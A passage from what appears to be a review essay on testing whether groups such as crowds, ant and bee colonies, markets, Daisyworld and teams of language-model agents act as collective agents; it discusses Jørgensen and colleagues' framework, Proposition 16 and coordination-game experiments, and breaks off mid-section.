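Jørgensen and colleagues show that the agents in the original example can again be modelled as one under a different notion of rationality, called first-mover rationality. Each agent chooses as if it moved first and the other would then play a best response, which requires beliefs about which others are agents and what they want. If those beliefs are correct, each agent works out that choosing 1 gives a payoff of 2 and choosing 0 gives a payoff of 1, so both choose 1. As long as they break ties in the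 same way, they will choose the best combination whatever payoffs the experimenter sets, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction.

Agents with first-mover rationality cannot always be modelled as one agent. For example, a couple may want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. If each chooses as a first mover and expects the other to follow, one will go to the opera and the other to the match. Whether a pair counts as one agent therefore depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

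### Unrelated agents can pass

The definition also includes groups that hardly anyone would call collective agents. Suppose a baker in Oslo sets her prices to maximize her profit, and a violinist in Lima practises as much as she needs to play her best. Replace them with one agent who sets both the prices and the hours of practice to maximize the sum of profit and musical quality. Because neither activity affects the other, the sum is highest when profit and musical quality are each maximized separately. The one-agent model will therefore correctly predict the prices and hours of practice after any change to the bakery or the concert hall.

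The example is made up, but it follows from placing no limits on what goal the collective agent can have. In the office without orchids, ten workers who each cool only their own desk would also pass as one agent that wants everybody to be comfortable.

An experimenter can expose such a group by creating a conflict between what is best for each member and what is best for the supposed collective. Suppose two workers each sit beside a window. Opening a window gives the worker beside it 3 units of comfort, but the draught takes 4 from the other worker. If both act for themselves, they will both open their windows, and each will end up 1 unit worse off than if both windows had stayed shut. A single agent that wanted the highest total comfort would keep both shut.

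Someone determined to find a collective agent could still attribute an odder goal to the group, one that counts each worker's benefit from the nearest window but ignores the draughts. This is another reason to specify the supposed goal before running the test.

### Members whose rules never change

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove Proposition 16, which rules out collective agency in groups whose members' rules stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. Such members can still react to their surroundings. For example, a walker who always steps behind someone going the same way reacts to the crowd, but would keep following this rule even if doing so started to slow everyone down.

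According to the proposition, a group decision cannot be a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction if two conditions hold:

1. All the parts that lie behind the decision have fixed rules.
2. The value mappings preserve every distinction in what the decision directly depends on.

The proof compares any two sets of circumstances in the simpler model. Because the abstraction is strong, an experimenter can bring about both in the detailed model. The parts use the same rules in both, so they respond to the same observations in the same way. The mappings preserve those observations, so the group's decision must also depend on them in the same way. The group therefore keeps the same policy in all circumstances, so it is not a non-trivial agent, which would have to change its policy in some of them.

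The second condition matters because a coarse record can make a fixed rule look adaptable. Suppose walkers stop whenever the gap in front of them is less than a metre, but the simpler model records only whether the gap is "crowded", meaning less than two metres. If half of the crowded gaps are under a metre, half of the walkers facing them stop. The experimenter then narrows the corridor so that nine in ten crowded gaps are under a metre, and nine in ten of the walkers facing them stop. The crowd seems to have adopted a more cautious policy, although every walker is using the same rule as before.

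The proposition gives a precise version of one reason for denying that lanes of walkers are an agent. But whether a rule is fixed can depend on the frame, as it did for a language model that adapts within a conversation. Suppose workers always follow the instructions on a whiteboard and rewrite them after a bad day. If we model each day as a new round, their rule changes between rounds, so the first condition fails and the proposition doesn't apply. The same could be true of any group that keeps a record of its results outside its members.

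The proposition does not work in reverse either. The two agents with the shared payoff both adapt, but this does not make them a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues present the result as a first example and call for a more complete theory of when agency emerges.

### Five countries voting on pollution

To see how well one agent can stand in for many people, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, the smallest with 99 citizens and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

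*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the total for all five countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore benefit from some pollution at home, but suffer from the total. The interventions lower citizens' values of *a*, as a tax or a campaign might.

The simpler model treats each country as one agent, with a utility of the same form and its own numbers *A*, *B* and *D*. If every country plays a best response to the others, each will pollute by

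*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

For the first two voting methods in the table below, Jørgensen and colleagues estimated *D*/*B* from simulations that changed only the preferences of people in other countries. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to turn the 1,000 citizens' preference changes into a value of *A*/*B* for each country, and tested it on another 500. The baseline always predicts the outcome that occurs without an intervention. The table gives the average error for each voting method, summed over the five countries.

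| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

For scale, if all citizens had preferences in the middle of the simulated ranges, the countries' total equilibrium pollution would be about 8.3 under the first method.

In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them a reason to be honest. The country then chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility for its citizens. This total has exactly the form used in the simpler model, so the country is certain to behave like one agent, and the error of 0.062 comes from imperfect learning of the mapping. In median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. This method doesn't guarantee that the country will behave like one agent,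 and the error is a little over twice as large, though still small.

### Choosing a dictator by lot

The random dictator method picks one citizen from each country by lot, and the five dictators then choose pollution levels that are best responses to one another. In each draw, every country does exactly what an agent with its dictator's utility would do. So although the one-agent model did worse than the baseline here, that result does not show that the countries failed to act as agents.

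The model fails because it predicts a single pollution level for each country without knowing who won the draw. Suppose half of a country's citizens would choose a level of 2 and the other half a level of 4. A prediction of 3 is always off by 1, and even a perfect model of every citizen could not reduce the average error without knowing the result of the draw. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition compares probabilities of outcomes, so a fairer test would be whether the model predicts 2 and 4 equally often. They instead interpret the result as showing that a mapping for this method is difficult to learn.

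Another fair test would keep the same dictators while changing people's preferences. The one-agent model should then fit very well, but the agent would be the dictator rather than the country, because changing everyone else's preferences would have no effect. The country also has no lasting goal of its own when the dictator changes from one vote to the next. These are better reasons to deny it collective agency than the error of 5.077, which mostly reflects the lottery.

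### Freedom in choosing the mappings

The low errors for the other two methods also show only that the network has learned to predict the votes, not that the countries have goals. Once the network has a value of *D*/*B* for every country, it can produce any five pollution levels by setting each country's *A*/*B* to 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*)*Q*). It also receives the preference changes of all 1,000 citizens and can use any of them to adjust any country's goal. A flexible enough network could therefore fit almost any voting method with predictable results, even one that gave citizens the opposite of what they wanted.

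A stricter test would let each country's *A*/*B* depend only on its own citizens. The country's goal would then have to account for its response to changes abroad without being adjusted to fit. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting would pass, since each country's utility is the sum of its own citizens' utilities. The simulation does not show whether median voting would pass. Comparing the model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming any agents, would also help, because the baseline ignores the interventions.

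This problem takes an extreme form in neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be as complicated as needed. The researchers also tested language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They replaced parts of a model's internal activity with its activity on another sentence, and checked whether the output changed as an algorithm for the task predicted. With a complicated enough mapping, the output changed as predicted every time.

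Sutter and colleagues' theorem is about neural networks, but it points to a risk in studying groups too. If a researcher can redefine what counts as the group's decision after seeing the results, the apparent agency may come from the mapping rather than the group. Jørgensen and colleagues require the mappings to respect the variable alignment, but let any further restrictions on the intervention mappings depend on the context. In the simulation, they treat all the citizens' preferences as one variable, so the alignment does not separate the countries.

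Geiger and colleagues recommend using generalization and prediction to approach such questions. For a group, that could mean fixing the mappings after one kind of intervention and then testing them on another kind. The 500 test interventions in the voting simulation were new, but they came from the same distribution as the training ones.

Knowing how a group works internally could also help to decide which mappings are reasonable. *Explaining collective agency* criticizes interpretivists who treat groups as black boxes, and argues for an account in which the members' own intentional states matter. Jørgensen and colleagues call their approach black-box because only the success of the predictions counts. But their method starts from a detailed model of the members, so someone must already know a good deal about how the group works internally.

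### Equilibria and real groups

Jørgensen and colleagues' models describe the equilibria where agents settle, not how they get there. This is convenient when the route does not matter, but learning programs can also cycle without settling. If one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, each may keep switching in response to the last move. An equilibrium model does not represent such cycles. It also cannot predict which equilibrium the two agents with the shared payoff will reach, or how long they will take to leave a bad one.

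The framework allows weaker standards of rationality, such as choosing a nearly best response. This makes it more realistic, but it also gives the researcher another choice that can help a group pass the test. The definition of an abstraction requires an exact match, whereas a real experiment would have to set in advance how large an error to accept.

Jørgensen and colleagues have so far tried the method only on simulated votes, for which they chose the citizens' utilities themselves. To apply it to a real country, a researcher would have to estimate what the citizens want and how they expect one another to vote. If the one-agent model then disagreed with the detailed one, that could be because the estimates were wrong rather than because the country is not an agent.

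## Crowds, insect colonies, markets and ecosystems under the tests

Jørgensen and colleagues tried their method on simulated voters. For decades, researchers have also run experiments that disturb real groups. Most wanted to learn how the groups work, not whether any of them is an agent, so few of their experiments fit the tests exactly. The experiments still show which kinds of response each group produces, and often whether an account of the members is enough to explain those responses.

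### People in corridors and doorways

Lanes of walkers usually form again after something breaks them up. If every walker follows a fixed rule, as in the simplest models, Proposition 16 rules out collective agency as long as the experimenter's record is detailed enough.

Real walkers seem to do more than follow a fixed rule. Hisashi Murakami and colleagues (2021) had two groups of 27 people walk towards each other and, in some runs, gave three of them a task on a phone. With those three at the front of their group, lanes took longer to form, and people without phones slowed down too. The researchers concluded that walkers normally anticipate one another's movements, which is hard when the other person is looking at a screen. People who can anticipate can presumably also change their habits if stepping behind someone stops being useful. A crowd of such people may therefore adapt to changed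 consequences, and Proposition 16 does not exclude it. But each walker has a private reason to adapt, because each wants to reach the other end without a collision.

People at a narrow exit can slow everyone down by each doing what is best for themselves. José Pastor and colleagues (2015) found that people who pushed harder to get through a door took longer to clear the room. Sheep entering a barn and grains sliding through a gap showed the same effect. If the crowd were a single agent trying to empty the room, it would push less.

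The psychologist Alexander Mintz had already tested this conflict in 1951 by changing what each person stood to gain. Each participant held a string tied to a cone inside a bottle. Only one cone could fit through the neck at a time, and water was rising from below. In some trials, participants won money if they got their cone out dry and paid a fine if it got wet. Cones jammed the neck in more than half of these trials. When Mintz offered no money and asked the group to cooperate, there were no serious jams.

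Both conditions used the same bottle, and in both the best joint plan was to take turns. Only the private stakes differed. A group whose own goal was to get all the cones out would have taken turns in either condition, so the competing groups fail the test. The cooperating groups acted much as a single agent would, but only on one task that Mintz had set them. Like Pettit's strangers on the beach, they had no procedure for deciding what to do next.

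### Harvester ants at work

Deborah Gordon, a biologist at Stanford, has spent much of her career disturbing colonies of red harvester ants. According to Stanford Magazine's *life in the colonies*, her team has stacked toothpicks on nest mounds, blocked foraging trails and removed ants with tiny vacuums. In experiments she described to the Stanford University News Service, she marked each ant with a color for its task, such as green for foraging or blue for cleaning the nest, then made a mess near the nest or put out extra food.

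A grant summary on Grantome reports that when Gordon gave a colony extra maintenance work, it did less foraging, so the tasks depended on one another. After a disturbance, five-year-old colonies put more emphasis on foraging than two-year-old ones. The older colonies also responded the same way each time she repeated an experiment, while the younger ones responded in many different ways. Individual ants live only about a year, so the older colonies did not have more experienced workers. Their consistency persisted through worker turnover, as a corporation's procedures persist through staff turnover.

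Each ant can still follow simple rules. Gordon's review *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* explains how a colony matches its foraging to the supply of seeds. An ant waiting inside the nest is more likely to go out if it often touches antennae with foragers bringing back food. A forager searches until it finds a seed, so when seeds are plentiful, foragers come back sooner and more ants go out. No ant has to know how much food there is or how much the colony needs.

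Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013) tested this link by changing the rate at which foragers returned, in 94 trials with 17 colonies over three years. The rate at which ants left the nest changed with it, and the effect was stronger in humid air, when ants lose less water outside. Like giving desk fans to the workers in the two offices, the intervention changed only the signal the colonies normally receive when seeds are available. They responded to it even though the supply of seeds had not changed.

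To test for adaptation to changed consequences, an experimenter would have to make the signal misleading for a long time. For weeks, the experimenter could delay returning foragers whenever seeds were plentiful and let them straight in whenever seeds were scarce. A colony that adapted would learn to send out more ants when few came back. Nothing in Gordon's account of the contacts would produce that change. Natural selection might produce it over many generations, but then the creation process would have adapted rather than the colony.

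Ant colonies, however, can change how they get food. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* reports an experiment in which colonies found a syrup feeder and, 15 minutes later, a second one with three times as many feeding holes. When the first feeder had one hole, most foragers moved to the second within about ten minutes. When the first had nine holes, the colony kept using mainly that feeder, even though the second had 27. The ants therefore switched when crowding made the first feeder hard to use, and not simply because the second was larger.

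Another test is whether behaviour stops when its result is no longer worth having. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes a version by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes that food unappealing to it. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson regards the pressing as a habit rather than goal-directed action.

The same idea applies to a colony that has eaten enough. *Individual crop loads provide local control for collective food intake* describes an experiment with ants starved for three to five weeks. The researchers walled off half of a colony while the other half fed, then let the hungry half join the sated one. They attribute the colony's control of its intake to each forager's crop, the pouch in which it carries liquid food. Hungry nestmates empty a forager's crop quickly, and it soon goes back for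 more. When everyone is full, it has nobody to unload to. The colony's intake can therefore follow its hunger, although each forager responds only to how full its own crop is.

### Choosing a nest

Rock ants (*Temnothorax*) live in small cavities and have to move when an experimenter removes the roof of their nest. Stephen Pratt and colleagues worked out how a colony chooses a new nest. A scout that finds a good cavity soon starts leading nestmates there one at a time, but it waits longer if the cavity is poor. Once enough ants are in a cavity, the scouts switch to carrying the rest of the colony in. Better sites usually reach this quorum first, so the colony can choose between two sites even if most of its scouts have seen only one.

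Sasaki and Pratt (2011) compared how colonies and lone ants chose between two nests. One nest was darker and the other had a smaller entrance, both features that the ants like. The experimenters sometimes added a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the two but not the other. This changed lone ants' preference between the original nests but not colonies' preference, so in this respect the colonies were more consistent than their members.

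Honeybee swarms choose nests in a similar way, with scouts dancing longer for better sites. On an island off Maine with few natural nest sites, Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered each of five swarms one roomy box and four cramped ones, and four swarms chose the roomy box. Seeley, Camazine and Sneyd (1991) came closer to testing for changed consequences, though with food instead of nests. They put two syrup feeders in opposite directions from a hive, one much sweeter than the other, and swapped the syrups at midday. Within a few hours, most foragers were visiting the feeder that had become sweeter.

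There is also some evidence that colonies change how they choose. Nigel Franks and colleagues (2003) found that rock ants accept a smaller quorum in harsh conditions, so they move sooner but make more mistakes. A fixed rule that takes the weather into account would explain this. Sasaki and Pratt later had colonies move several times when only one feature, such as entrance size, distinguished the good nests. The colonies then gave that feature more weight in a new choice. If individual scouts learned this, their rules were not fixed, and Proposition 16 does not apply. But learning which feature is informative is a weaker result than reversing a preference. A stricter experiment would flood dark nests every time and test whether the colony came to prefer light ones.

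The colonies' passing results seem to be a discovery about them rather than an error in the test, even though simple rules seem to explain what the ants do. A stadium crowd's behavior can be explained by its members' own goals, since each person wants to get home. But a scout that has visited only one cavity cannot be choosing the better of two for its own reasons. The ants' rules explain how the colony chooses, much as neurons explain how a person does, without supplying a rival set of goals. The clearest evidence, however, is only that colonies change the means they use. The results also fit Pettit's view that colonies are organic agents.

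### A market and a firm

In classroom experiments, Vernon Smith (1962) gave each buyer a card with the most they could pay and each seller a card with the least they could accept, then let them call out bids and offers. Within a few rounds, prices usually settled near the level where supply equals demand, which none of the students could have worked out from their own card. In some sessions Smith changed the cards halfway through, and the price moved towards the new level.

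A constructed example shows why a single agent could seem to be running a market. Five buyers would pay at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for a lamp, and five sellers would accept at least 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. At a price between 5 and 6, three lamps change hands. The buyers value them at 24 and the sellers at 9, so the total gain is 15, the largest possible. If the experimenter raises every seller's costs by 4, the price settles between 7 and 8, two lamps change hands and the total gain is 6, again the largest possible. An agent that cared only about total gain would have arranged the same sales in both cases, so the traders in this example can be modeled as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as a possible collective agent even though its members have different objectives.

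Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) ran markets in which computer programs made random bids and offers, subject only to a ban on trading at a loss. These markets captured nearly all of the possible gain from trade, even though the programs had no aims and learned nothing. A market's success at this task is therefore poor evidence that it pursues total gain.

Markets also switch to other means when the usual ones are blocked. When war closed the Suez Canal in 1967, ships carried oil and grain around southern Africa instead. Each shipowner had a contract to fulfil, so the rerouting was like the crowd walking round to the next gate.

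To tell a market from a firm, the experimenter needs a cost that the traders do not bear. Suppose someone turns the lamp-makers' chimneys so that the smoke from making each lamp does 2 units of damage to a nearby laundry. With the original costs, three sales produce a net gain of 15 − 6 = 9, while the best two produce 14 − 4 = 10. The traders will still make the third sale, because its buyer and seller gain 1 between them. A firm that owned the workshops, the shops and the laundry would stop at two sales once its managers learned about the damage.

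The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that people can bargain over such damage. The laundry would gain by offering the third buyer and seller 1.5 to call off their sale, and they would gain by accepting. If bargaining is easy, the market also stops at two lamps, so the experimenter would have to rule out side payments. A firm could fail this test if it paid each workshop manager only for the lamps that workshop sold. If it passes, the experimenter still has to find out whether the decision came from one owner or from a procedure that would survive the owner's departure. A firm is not necessarily a collective agent, but it can have a way to weigh one member's loss against another's gain, which a market without bargaining lacks.

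### Ecosystems and Daisyworld

Ecosystems can also return to an earlier state. In the late 1960s Daniel Simberloff and E. O. Wilson killed all the insects and spiders on several small mangrove islands in Florida. Within a year, most of the islands had nearly as many species as before, but many of the species were different. Whether this counts as a return therefore depends on whether the experimenter compares the number of species or the list of species. New arrivals and local extinctions are enough to explain the number, without assuming that the islands had it as a goal.

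A stronger case for regulation comes from a model. James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis holds that life helps keep the Earth fit for life. Critics objected that organisms would need foresight to do this. Lovelock invented the model to show that they would not, according to Wood, Ackland and colleagues (*Daisyworld*, 2008). Watson and Lovelock's *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (1983) describes an imaginary planet with only two species, a black daisy and a white one.

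Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight that falls on them, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%. A patch of black daisies is therefore always warmer than a patch of white ones, by 10°C with Watson and Lovelock's settings. If one colour covers a fraction *a* of the planet and a fraction *x* is bare, that colour spreads at the rate

*a*(*xβ* − 0.3), where *β* = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*)².

Here 0.3 is the death rate and *T* is the temperature of that colour's own patches in degrees Celsius. Growth is fastest at 22.5°C and stops at about 5°C and 40°C.

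When both colours have stopped spreading and shrinking, *xβ* must equal 0.3 for each, so both have the same *β*. Their temperatures must therefore be equally far from 22.5°C, and since they are 10 degrees apart, the black patches are at 27.5°C and the white ones at 17.5°C. This holds however bright the sun is, as long as both colours survive. *β* is then 0.918, which leaves 33% of the planet bare. The mix of colours changes with the sun's brightness, as the following values calculated from Watson and Lovelock's equations show.

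| Brightness of the sun | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Black cover | White cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6°C | 24.6°C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9°C | 21.8°C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9°C | 20.1°C | 10% | 58% |

The planet even gets slightly cooler as the sun gets brighter. Watson and Lovelock stress that it regulates its temperature without any reference temperature in the system, whereas a thermostat has one set on its dial.

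In the next, constructed intervention, a dye turns every black daisy white and every white daisy black at brightness 1.0, and their seeds inherit the new colour. The planet is now 40% black and 27% white, and its temperature jumps from 21.8 to 31.7°C. The newly black daisies overheat and die back, while the newly white ones spread. Because the equations depend only on colour, the planet returns to 27% black and 40% white, at 21.8°C, but the two lines of daisies have swapped shares. Regulation survives a complete reversal of their effects, whereas a torpedo's steering would fail if its rudder were connected the wrong way round.

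Whether the planet has adapted depends on what the experimenter calls its policy. If the area each line covers is a state of the planet, the daisies have only returned to equilibrium, like a marble in a bowl, and their rule for growing hasn't changed. But the experimenter could instead call those areas the planet's action and their response to sunlight its policy. Before the dye, a brighter sun favoured the second line, and afterwards it favours the first. On this description, the planet passes because it reversed its policy when the effects of its actions reversed. Proposition 16 supports the first description, because the daisies' rule is fixed and depends on local temperature and bare ground, which the second description leaves out. The same doubt applies to the honeybees at the swapped feeders, since the number of bees at each feeder could also be a state.

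Even an experimenter who accepts the second description may misidentify the end. If daisies grew fastest at 30°C instead of 22.5°C, the planet at brightness 1.0 would settle at 30.5°C. If temperature had no effect on growth, the mix of daisies would stop responding to how each colour affects temperature. Under Kenton and colleagues' procedure, growth would therefore count as the end and temperature as only a means.

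Watson and Lovelock changed their Daisyworld model so that white clouds formed above the black daisies. The black daisies were still warmer than the white ones, but more of them now made the planet colder. The white daisies died out, because both colours now cooled the planet and the warmer black ones coped better with the cold. The black daisies still stabilized the temperature. Watson and Lovelock explain that life can push the temperature either way, but eventually reaches a point where more growth makes conditions worse for itself, and it settles there.

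Suppose black daisies remain 5 degrees warmer than the planet's average but now cool the planet, while white daisies remain 5 degrees cooler but now warm it. This swap corresponds to the redirected duct in the office with orchids. If the planet starts with 27% black and 40% white daisies at brightness 1.0, it warms up, which favours the white daisies. They warm it further, and the black daisies die out. White daisies end up covering 38% of the ground on a planet at 40°C, compared with 26.9°C if there were no daisies. The planet's temperature still changes little with the sun (a 10% brighter sun would warm it by about one degree instead of seven), but it now stays near a level that suits neither colour.

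A gardener could maximize the number of daisies by keeping 39% of the planet covered in black daisies and 28% in white ones, at 22.5°C. Without a gardener, the daisies do not stay at that mix, because a few extra white ones are enough to start the warming. Daisyworld therefore fails when the growth of each line conflicts with the growth of daisies as a whole.

### Unity of purpose

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha proposed a condition, unity of purpose, that helps explain why Daisyworld fails and an ant colony may not. An organism has unity of purpose if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. Treating an organism as an agent makes it harder to understand if it lacks this unity. The condition adds to the three responses because it concerns why a system's parts do what they do, as well as how the whole behaves.

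In his 2022 paper, Okasha says that unity of purpose in a person consists of having goals that are consistent with one another and acting in ways that tend to further them. He illustrates the biological version with an ant infected by a liver fluke. The ant forages by day, which helps it survive, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and become the fluke's next host. Because the two behaviors serve different interests, a biologist who assumed a single goal would misunderstand one of them.

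The goals version can apply to crowds and markets, which did not evolve as units. People at an exit all want to get out, but each would rather go first, and in Mintz's experiment that conflict was enough to block the bottle. Buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones, even when their trades happen to produce the largest total gain. On Daisyworld, the two colours of daisy compete for the same ground, and there is no population of planets among which selection could have favoured good regulators. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that mutation and selection among the daisies can widen the range over which the planet regulates its temperature and improve its response to disturbance. This is a reason not to treat improvement over time as proof that the whole has a purpose.

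Insect colonies come much closer to meeting the condition. Most workers do not reproduce, so they pass on their genes mainly by helping relatives who do. *Insect societies as divided organisms*, by Joan Strassmann and David Queller, describes this common purpose and its limits, such as disagreements between queens and workers over the proportion of males and females to raise. Twyman and Gardner (2026) note that earlier mathematical treatments of the group as an adaptive individual assumed no selection within the group and no division into classes. Queens and workers are separate classes, so Twyman and Gardner developed a theory of colony-level adaptation that allows for classes.

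According to Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they resemble superorganisms of this kind. Wilson doubts that the condition can separate agents from other groups so sharply, because unity comes in degrees. In one species of fire ant, for example, workers with a particular gene variant kill queens that lack it. People also remain agents despite a good deal of inner conflict.

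The nest experiments were a weak test of the colonies' unity, because a queen and her workers all need a sound nest. An experimenter could instead study a matter on which their interests differ, or remove whatever limits the conflict. Honeybee workers, for instance, eat eggs laid by other workers, which leaves nearly all reproduction to the queen. If an experimenter protected those eggs for several generations of workers, more workers might start to lay and fewer might forage. That would mean the colony's unity depends on this policing, much as a firm's may depend on its auditors.

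## What experiments on groups of AI agents have tested

In some ways, groups of AI agents are easier to experiment on than ant colonies or markets. A researcher can give every member the same instructions, change one sentence for some of the groups, run each version hundreds of times and keep a complete record. However, Jørgensen and colleagues tested their definition of a collective agent only on simulated votes. Most researchers who work with groups of language models have studied how well the models coordinate, usually by giving every member a goal and measuring how well the group achieved it.

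### Ten numbers that must add up

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten language-model agents play a guessing game that psychologists developed for people. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk to each other or see each other's numbers, and they do not know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

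Suppose the target is 123 and all ten agents search by halving the range, as Riedl's instructions advised. They all guess 25 (totaling 250, too high), then 12 (120, too low), 18 (180, too high), 15 (150, too high) and 13 (130, too high). To each agent, 12 now seems too low and 13 too high, and there is no whole number in between. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can reach 123 only if its members don't all guess the same number. For example, seven could guess 12 and three could guess 13.

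A single agent that controlled all ten numbers could find any target in at most nine rounds by repeatedly halving the range of possible totals, which runs from 0 to 500. A group that gets stuck therefore cannot be modelled as one agent that always chooses the best combination of guesses.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the instructions for the game. In the persona condition, each agent also received a description of a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, the agents received personas and instructions to consider what the others might guess and adjust their guesses to complement the group.

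The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often the GPT-4.1 groups hit the target. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, whose groups succeeded at the following rates.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

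Success rates were higher with personas for all four models, but adding the instruction to think about the other agents raised them further only for Llama 3.1 70B, and only slightly. Qwen3 agents often kept returning to the question of how 8 could be too low when 9 was too high. Riedl reduced this problem by telling them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

### Synergy without a goal

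Riedl was mainly interested in synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two switches control a staircase lamp, so that flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. You can't tell whether the lamp is on from the position of one switch, but you can from the positions of both. Two thermometers that always show the same reading provide redundant information, since either would be enough. A source can also provide unique information. Information decomposition expresses the total information that two sources provide about a target as the sum of the redundant information, the information unique to each source, and the synergy.

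Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They acknowledge that this is difficult to measure, because standard measures of information give only three equations for the four parts of the decomposition, so a researcher must first choose a definition of redundancy. Researchers have proposed several definitions, some based on incompatible requirements, and none is best for every purpose.

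Riedl first measured whether two agents' current guesses together reveal something about their next guesses that neither reveals alone. By this measure, 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and 18% of the theory-of-mind groups showed significant synergy. Riedl also calculated a score for each group from how well its current error predicts its next error:

score = I(current error; next error) − sum over agents of I(agent's current guess; next error),

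where I is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity provides about another. After correction for chance, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions. However, only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant score on their own, when chance alone should produce about 5%, so the finding depends on pooling many groups.

A positive score does not require a goal. Suppose a faulty timer flips one of the two staircase switches, chosen at random, every minute. The lamp alternates between on and off, so its current state perfectly predicts its next state, which gives 1 bit. Neither switch alone predicts the lamp's next state, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If ten agents alternate in unison between guessing too high and too low, each agent's guess perfectly predicts the group's next error, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A well-drilled rowing crew could also score badly, even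 if it was determined to win. Riedl and Rosas recognize that redundancy can make the score negative even when there is synergy.

The clearest difference Riedl found between the conditions was that, after he removed trends over time, the guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind groups. However, the three predicted it no better than the most informative two, so he attributed the stability of these groups to alignment between pairs rather than to more complex synergy. Agents in the theory-of-mind groups also differed from one another more consistently, with some regularly guessing higher than others.

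These results led Riedl to describe the theory-of-mind groups as an "integrated, goal-directed unit". Riedl and Rosas write that the instruction steered the groups from chaos into a stable state, and that groups perform better when their members are both aligned and different. The claim about performance is based on a regression in which synergy and redundancy predicted success together, but neither did alone. Some of the synergy results also changed with the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, synergy appeared only in the plain and persona groups under one correction for trends over time, and only in the theory-of-mind groups under a stricter one.

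Even if the measurements are right, "goal-directed" is too strong a description of the group. Riedl told every agent that its goal was to help its group reach the number, so we can describe each group as ten agents with the same goal. The instruction to complement the others affected how they coordinated by changing what each member tried to do. Riedl warns that synergy is a structural property that also arises in simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition.

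### People and models in the same game

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people who had played the same game in groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. Players learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learned by how much.

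Human groups of two or three took an average of 4.3 rounds when they knew the size of the error and 9.3 when they didn't. Groups of Deepseek-V3 agents of the same size, prompted to answer without reasoning first, took 8.5 rounds with this information and 7.6 without it. A single agent controlling all the numbers would need only two rounds with this information, one to learn the error and one to remove it, so even the human groups were some way from acting as one agent.

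The models' main problem was overreaction. For every 10 points the total was too high, human groups lowered it by about 7.7 on average, while groups of models lowered it by about 13.9. If the models always reacted this way, an error of 10 would become −3.9 and then 1.5, crossing the target each time. This is a milder form of the torpedo's problem. It might arise because each agent tries to correct the whole error, so that in a group of ten, the total changes by ten times the error.

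In the larger human groups, some players avoided this by submitting the same number throughout a game, which left the corrections to the others. When players knew the size of the error, 19% of people in groups of 10 to 17 used this approach. None of the models did. The human groups also improved from one game to the next, while most groups of models did not.

Changing the feedback intervenes on what a group knows, and the human groups made better use of the change. This does not show that the group had a goal of its own, because every player wanted the same total. Maini and colleagues also trained a model to keep its number more often by rewarding it for doing so. The training changed the members from outside, so even if it helps groups converge, the groups did not find the new policy themselves.

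### When more information makes a group worse off

A harder test for a group is a game in which each member's interest conflicts with the group's. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) gave groups of ten identical agents six games, three of which were of this kind. They kept the payoffs fixed and varied how many of the other agents' past choices each agent could see, from none to all.

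One experiment used a public-goods game. In an illustrative version, each of ten agents has 10 coins and can put any number of them into a pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends up with 20 coins. But each coin an agent contributes returns 0.2 coins to that agent, so it does better by keeping its coins whatever the others do. If all the agents keep their coins, each ends up with 10.

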